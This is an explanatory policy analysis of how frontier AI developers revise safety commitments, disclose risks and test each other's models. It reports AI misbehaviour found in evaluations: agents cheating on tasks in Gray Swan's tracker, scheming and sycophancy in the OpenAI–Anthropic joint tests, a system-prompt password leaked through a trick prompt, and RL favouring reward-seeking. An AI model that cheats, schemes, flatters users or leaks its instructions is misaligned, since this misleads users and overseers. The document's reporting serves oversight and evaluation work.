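Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the policy's central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

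The October 2024 version widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI published a similar clause six months later.

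Anthropic also loosened the policy for reasons unrelated to rivals. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in 2024 it doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, because testing every three months had crowded out more thorough work. On 14 May 2025 it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop, saying that criminals were more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to that standard. The timing suggests a deadline may have played a part, but the technical argument could still be right.

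Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, ended the company's promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. For AI that can automate research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing the model. Its own plan promises considerably less, namely ambitious security research, fuller logs of internal development and published risk reports.

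Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on every developer. It argued that if one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

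Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December. Its two promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, those past a threshold for AI-accelerated research that Anthropic said in November it had met:

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
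- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay until it can.

Anthropic makes a weaker promise about safeguards in general. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

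Neither promise to delay covers a close race against careless or secretive rivals. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but has not committed to it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve Anthropic's risk reports. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and independent trust must approve the report too. The report must then compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe its efforts to obtain regulation, though the company can redact trade secrets from the public version.

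Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers public goals. Mowshowitz pointed out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

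People also dispute what Anthropic had promised. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the revision, one commenter conceded that an early description of such policies, which spoke of delaying "if needed", did not explicitly mean pausing alone, but found it odd to read that phrase as "unless other groups are not also delaying". The exception in the 2024 version partly supports Anthropic, since anyone who read that version closely would have known that Anthropic could set the promise aside because of competition. But Anthropic went further in 2026 by removing the rule to which the exception applied.

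### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends some protections for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because Google does not commit to confirming what a rival has done or to staying more careful than that rival.

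Meta and Microsoft account for rivals' models when they measure risk. Under their February 2025 frameworks, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models anyone can download. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, a new one adds less and may get a lower risk rating without either company having to invoke an exception.

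In its biological and chemical category, OpenAI compares the help a model provides with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic measures the danger of novel weapons against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a rival's release cannot make the same model look safer.

xAI's August 2025 framework sets numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in twenty questions on forbidden weapons topics. These limits don't depend on competitors' behaviour, though xAI can rewrite them. At all of these companies, their own executives or internal committees make the decisions.

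### Two companies, each with a clause

Suppose companies A and B both have OpenAI's clause, safeguards can be scored from 0 to 1, and both frameworks normally require a score of 0.8. Before A relaxes its safeguards, it must know that B's model has crossed a danger threshold and how well B's safeguards work. It must also know whether relaxing them would give attackers anything they cannot already get from B.

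Anyone can test whether B's public chatbot resists jailbreaks, but A can seldom see how B guards its model weights or monitors staff use of its models. A model whose weights B has published is the easiest to check, because outsiders can study it directly and try to remove its safeguards.

If company A confirms that company B's level of care is 0.5, A may lower its own to any level above 0.5 that does not meaningfully raise overall risk. B cannot then cite A as an excuse to lower its own, because A is still the more careful of the two. If both start at 0.8 and judge each other correctly, neither can lower its level first, because a company that does so must stay above its rival.

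Such a rule fails if the companies misjudge each other. Suppose each underestimates the other's level of safeguards by 0.1 and settles 0.05 above its estimate. B starts at 0.8, but A thinks B is at 0.7 and moves to 0.75. B then thinks A is at 0.65 and moves to 0.7. After another round, A is at 0.65 and B is at 0.6, and each believes it is the more careful company. The duty to announce a change and support it with evidence helps because B can correct A's mistake by publishing better information about itself.

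When a rival publishes nothing, the two real policies point in opposite directions:

| What the evidence shows about rivals | OpenAI | Anthropic, with a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has a dangerous model and weak safeguards | May relax, but must stay more protective | No promise to delay, unless clearly ahead |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Normal requirements apply | Must match them, and delay if necessary |
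| Nothing, because rivals stay silent | Normal requirements apply | No promise to delay, unless clearly ahead |

OpenAI needs proof about its rivals before it can relax its safety rules, so on paper it must stay strict when a rival discloses nothing. Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on such proof, so it is free not to delay if rivals stay silent. One promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful, so a single secretive rival is enough to stop it from applying. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence, all four would do so only 41% of the time. The other promise requires clear evidence that no rival is close behind, so it is less likely to apply when rivals don't disclose their capabilities.

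The policies also give rivals different reasons to disclose. A careless company gains from hiding its weak safeguards from OpenAI, which then has to maintain stronger ones. A careful company that publishes good evidence helps to bind Anthropic, but only if the others publish too. Fudenberg and Koh found the same difficulty in their model of two racing firms, where restraint can depend on each firm seeing soon enough what the other is doing. This reasoning also assumes that the companies read their own rules strictly, but OpenAI decides for itself what counts as rigorous confirmation.

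### Whether such clauses are reasonable

The case for a competitor clause is strongest for misuse. If a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses can get the same help from an equally capable model with no safeguards, the refusal protects few people and still burdens OpenAI and its legitimate customers. The case is much weaker for accidents with a company's own systems, because a model that escapes its developer's control adds a new danger however careless competitors have been.

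Some evidence supports Anthropic's claim that a careful company needs to stay at the frontier to have influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through competition. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is his own recollection, and it makes his strategy look good. But OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which risks to track. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. If companies adopt each other's strict rules in this way, they can also adopt each other's exceptions.

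Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A pause by the leader could therefore slow everyone a little, which weakens the argument that a company achieves nothing by pausing alone. Anthropic implicitly accepts this by promising to delay when it is clearly ahead.

The main objection to these clauses is that every company can cite the others to justify relaxing its own safeguards. If five developers each do this and each adds an independent 1% chance of a disaster, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they add a 4.9% chance. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. Letting a company respond to its rivals also weakens its safety promises when outsiders would most want to rely on them, because a company is most tempted to cut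 safeguards when a rival already has.

Both companies now say they want common rules instead. Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going past agreed capability limits, and that OpenAI did not define the first limit. Amodei wants a law that would let government agencies block training or release. If somebody checked that developers complied, either approach would spare a company from guessing what its rivals were doing.

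### What the companies did anyway

A safety framework shows what a company allows itself to do, but under pressure the company can be stricter or laxer than its framework. Outsiders have limited means of enforcing these frameworks. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and, like OpenAI, deals with legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of its competitor clause, which could mean that it has never needed to use it, or that rivals have affected its decisions through the ordinary review.

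Anthropic has recently done more than its commitments about competitors seem to require. It paused some training for several weeks after two incidents it reported in July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In November it delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic probably had neither a clear lead nor proof that all its rivals were careful, so its written commitments would have let it continue training. OpenAI also paused some training in August and September.

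These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that no company can slow down unless its rivals do. Anthropic's shares even rose on news of the November delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But the pauses were short, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research to make up part of the lost time. Neither company has yet had to choose between giving up its safeguards and accepting a lasting loss of competitive position.

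## Audits of what the companies publish

Researchers have scored AI companies' system cards, reports and websites to find out what the companies tell the public. Most of this work checks only whether a company has published anything on a topic, because checking accuracy requires access that few outsiders get. METR, the independent evaluator, got unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from publication for competitive reasons.

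### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A group based at Stanford University has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. (A foundation model, such as Claude or GPT-4, is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.) The index has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each by making the relevant information public. For one indicator, a company that gathers training data from the web must name its crawler, the program that collects the pages, and explain how a website can opt out. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google earned that point by documenting its crawler and a separate control for AI training. Other indicators cover data sources, access to the model and monitoring after release.

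Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that 13 companies averaged 41 points in its latest edition, from December 2025. The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in any edition. Among the frontier developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. xAI shared last place with the image company Midjourney, and neither disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it did to reduce them.

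Scores on the index have fallen since 2024 partly because the researchers added indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. Rankings among the same companies are better evidence of a real change. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that, among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025 and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Meta fell partly because it released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

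Scores also depend on whether a company cooperates. In 2024, the reports that companies sent the researchers revealed new information on an average of about 17 indicators per company. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports and the researchers wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Anthropic might have scored higher if it had submitted its own report.

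Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry safety body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Proprietary cost could explain this, since a frontier developer has more to lose than IBM by telling competitors how it built its model. Customer demand could also play a part, since IBM sells mainly to large organisations, which may require such information before they buy. The index measures neither influence, so it cannot separate their effects.

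### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, uses 37 indicators in six areas, and ten of the indicators concern information sharing. The institute converts grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

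None of the nine companies graded in the 2026 AI Safety Index scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) shows that Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

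The institute has added companies over time, which complicates comparisons between editions. In 2024 it graded six, giving Anthropic a C and the rest a D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In December 2025 it graded eight, and both OpenAI and Anthropic got a C+. OpenAI got a C in 2026, with a score only 0.02 short of another C+.

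The best grades for information sharing were a B+ and two B−'s. In existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control, the best were two D+'s and a D, and the other six companies failed. A company can therefore be fairly open about its safety work without convincing the experts that the work is adequate. These grades involve more judgement than the Stanford index's points, and a different panel might grade the same evidence differently.

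### Promises kept and promises rewritten

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on the public evidence that it had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies received zero.

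The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and kept its defences secret for fear of attackers. The scores therefore reflect both whether companies kept their promises and whether they said so. The study also covers companies with very different businesses, so the low average is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

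Companies can also rewrite a promise before they have to keep it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that AI Safety Index experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A study that compared each company's conduct only with its current rules would miss these changes, and might even find that the company had become better at keeping its promises.

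### When system cards arrive

A system card is most useful on the day a model comes out, when customers are deciding whether to rely on it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, although it had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limits and risk assessments. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing card, a spokesperson said the model had been tested before release. A Google manager told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. British lawmakers later criticised the delay.

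The releases below include the best-known late cards of 2025 and some that came on time.

| Release | Launch | System card | Explanation or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Card came when OpenAI extended access beyond its most expensive plan |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | Google called the first release experimental |
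| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day | |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | No official reason; an adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Same day | |
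| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same day | |

In their explanations, Google and OpenAI both accepted that important models need a card, but each decided for itself that a particular release did not qualify, or did not qualify yet. Google still called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental when thousands of people could already use it.

If competition causes delays, late cards should be more common when a rival has just launched a model. No published study appears to have tested this, and a few late cards that followed rivals' launches would be weak evidence because the companies release models so often. If five developers each launched a major model every 60 days, on unrelated dates, the chance that at least one of the other four had launched in the 14 days before any given release would be 1 − (1 − 14/60)⁴, or about 65%. About two-thirds of late cards would therefore be for models released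 within 14 days after a rival's launch, even if rivals had no effect.

A proper test would compare releases by the same company to see whether its cards come later when a rival has just launched. It would need many more releases than the table contains, and a rule fixed in advance for which ones count as major. In the last two rows, Anthropic and OpenAI launched competing models on the same day and both published their cards on time, which is weak evidence against the idea that rival launches delay cards. By then, however, California had begun to require large developers to publish some safety information at launch, which could explain why both were on time.

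A model card published on time can still lack detail. In the card for Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the training data section lists publicly available web documents, code, images, audio and video. That description would fit almost any large model, and it does not name the main data sources, which is one of the criteria in the Stanford index.

### Checking a risk report from the inside

Anthropic publishes reports on the overall risk from its models, and METR has compared parts of them with evidence from inside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It found that the evidence in the report did not establish the conclusion. Anthropic had relied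 partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Anthropic would have received full credit on an index that measured only whether it had published a risk assessment. METR found the faults because it examined the argument and the survey. But it noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

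METR got much deeper access later in the year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending on 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

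On 5 November it published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

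The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. On this measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to such tests than other companies do.

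METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other factors had probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025.

Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who looks only at public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Audits of system cards can miss unreleased models and may be out of date even on public ones. For example, the Stanford index of December 2025 scored xAI on Grok 3, five months after Grok 4 came out.

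### How the August report understated the acceleration

METR also reviewed Anthropic's statements in its public August 2026 risk report about the models Anthropic had by 15 July. Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. A doubling of progress is one of the danger thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2".

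The public statement was literally true if the figure was 1.97, but the error range around any such estimate is far wider than 0.03. The statement left out that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

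No one has shown that Anthropic chose the wording because of competitors. The wording could equally reflect caution about an uncertain estimate or a wish not to announce a threshold too early.

### Evidence withheld because of rivals

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

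This is a direct example of proprietary cost, because Anthropic said it withheld the information to keep competitors from using it. Outsiders usually have to guess at such a motive from a company's silence. Knowing how to speed up research with AI may be worth a great deal to a competitor. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress also comes from computing power, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so they would have to do their own work four to nine times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, settled on roughly ten times after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find.

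METR had access to data on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, and forecasts for a future model. A competitor that knew how Anthropic divided its computing power and which choices had worked could copy them without repeating the experiments. Zinner says the evidence METR could not publish included the forecasts, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow further progress.

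Anthropic did let METR publish the conclusion that it was moving about twice as fast. In Ding's model, news of a laboratory's progress prompts its rival to speed up, so that conclusion would be the dangerous thing to publish. The redactions may have made it harder for competitors to catch up, but the published conclusion may have given them a stronger reason to try.

The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the possibility that Anthropic's models would act against its wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but redacted nothing, which suggests that it does not routinely remove material from outside reviews. However, that review relied only on the internal risk report and had far less sensitive data to reveal.

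Outsiders cannot judge whether the November redactions were necessary. They would need to see the evidence and know what OpenAI, Google and others had already worked out for themselves. Revealing a method that every frontier developer already uses would not weaken Anthropic's competitive position. METR saw the evidence, but Anthropic had the final say over what METR could publish.

Even if the redactions did keep useful information from competitors, Anthropic's motive is uncertain, because the same redactions would both protect its business and avoid speeding up a race that Amodei considers dangerous. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that in September, while METR was working at the company, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down.

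A government could examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of it, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. Officials would then have to keep the report confidential, and would need enough expertise to distinguish trade secrets from information that is only embarrassing.

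### A threshold announced to investors

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. The announcement appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised version of its filing for investors. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Under Anthropic's policy, a company-wide doubling, meaning two years' normal progress in one year, counts if Anthropic either observes it or expects it. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

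Zinner's comparison of three versions of the filing shows how quickly the wording changed:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred in the past, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

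The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which concerns the company's expected progress rather than a single model. But anyone who read only the system card would have missed the more important news in the filing.

The dates suggest that METR's findings may have influenced the change, but Anthropic was already close to making the announcement on 2 November. The filing also came shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to mention the risk. Cotra had concluded from METR's published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

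A threshold based on expectations lets a company act before the danger arrives, which helps when an acceleration shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished. Such a threshold is also harder to audit. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

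## Joint testing, shared warnings and talks on pausing

Rivals are well placed to check each other's models, because they have the staff, the tests and a reason to look hard for problems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings on 27 August.

### The 2025 exchange of tests

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that then powered ChatGPT. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that work outside the model, since these would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results for Claude:

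| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them | Claude slightly ahead of o3, and further ahead of OpenAI's other models |
| Keeping a hidden password secret | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Claude behind o3 and o4-mini, but level with o3 in one scenario after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader |
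| Avoiding false statements | Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements |
| Scheming (secretly working against instructions) | Lowest rates for o3 and Sonnet 4; weaker results for o4-mini and for Opus 4 with reasoning switched on |

In the password test, OpenAI put a password in the model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. One prompt asked for a poem whose first letters would spell out the password, and Opus 4 refused. In another example, Opus 4 recognized the request as a trick but printed the password while explaining why it would not comply.

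Testers can interpret the results on false statements very differently. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 hard questions and gets half of the other 30 wrong, while a second declines 10 and gets half of the other 90 wrong. The first makes 15 false statements and the second makes 45, but the second also gives three times as many correct answers. OpenAI, whose models answered more often, said Claude was aware of its own uncertainty but that refusing so often limited its usefulness. A company with a more cautious model could have presented the same figures as a success.

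According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was the most robust model, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Claude was more cautious, but it often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions. Neither company found serious misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intend, in any of the models.

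OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. It knew its own models better than it knew Claude and had made few changes to its tests. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's models. That probably favoured Claude, which may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. The tests were also meant to be difficult, so they do not show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

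Neither company risked much in the exchange, because they tested models that anyone could already buy, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three weeks before the reports came out. OpenAI used its report to say that GPT-5 was less prone to flattery and false statements and harder to misuse, which made bad results for the older models a reason to upgrade.

Competition still hindered joint testing. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* says that Anthropic withdrew the special access soon after the tests because of a dispute over its terms of use. TechCrunch, however, reported at the time that Anthropic had cut off a different team at OpenAI, and that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this was unrelated to the joint tests. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, but safety testers and product teams can send the model very similar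 questions.

### A second agreement that stalled

In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to a more formal arrangement. According to a summary in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier that year a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses and dangers. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

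The promise about data addresses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A tester collects thousands of answers from a rival's model, including answers that normal safeguards would block, and could train its own model on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a podcast's summary of the reporting, according to which the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Neither company appears to have announced an agreement since, but the idea has gained support. Elon Musk proposed something similar at a conference, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it "the smartest safety idea in months".

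Ehsan suggests that legal liability may have been an obstacle. If a rival warns in writing that a model is dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, people harmed by the model can use the warning in court. Musk made the same point and said the liability "would be enormous". But a developer's own tests also leave written records that courts can order it to hand over. The main difference is that the developer cannot keep a rival's warning quiet, which is also why such a warning might work. No one involved has publicly said that liability ended the talks.

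Companies do not need an agreement to test models that rivals sell to the public. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with at least 14 models to look for harmful behaviour by AI agents. Eight of the models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Under an agreement, the tested company may also relax its safeguards, allow questions that would otherwise breach its terms, and get a chance to correct mistakes before publication.

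### Private warnings and joint papers

The Frontier Model Forum gives companies a more regular way to exchange warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. xAI was not a member.

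The Forum is probably better suited to warnings about jailbreaks than to warnings about capabilities. All the members gain from blocking a jailbreak before criminals try it on their models, especially if they rate its severity on a shared scale. A warning about a dangerous new capability is riskier to share there because the recipients are rivals, who never see private reports in Ding's model. The members exchange warnings in confidence, so outsiders cannot count the warnings or check whether a company has held one back.

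Researchers from competing companies also publish together. In July 2025 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research, set out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training tasks favour strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking the reward itself instead of doing what the developer wanted.

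Such a paper can help every developer without revealing how good any company's next model is. It is good evidence that safety researchers at rival companies can work together, but weaker evidence that their employers are willing to cooperate, because the companies give up little by allowing it.

### Gray Swan's public scores

An outside tester can compare companies without their agreement. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the startup's own tests. One part measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

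The difference between the top and bottom of this ranking is too large for a few unusual scenarios to explain, but the order near the top is less certain. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2. The two Google models' scores differ more than those of the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a customer learns more from a particular model's score than from its maker's name.

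Gray Swan sells security testing and protection for AI systems, and OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have sponsored its public hacking contests. It therefore earns money, or could, from some of the companies it ranks. That doesn't show that the scores are biased, but a buyer would want to know whether a developer had paid for tests or practised on similar scenarios beforehand.

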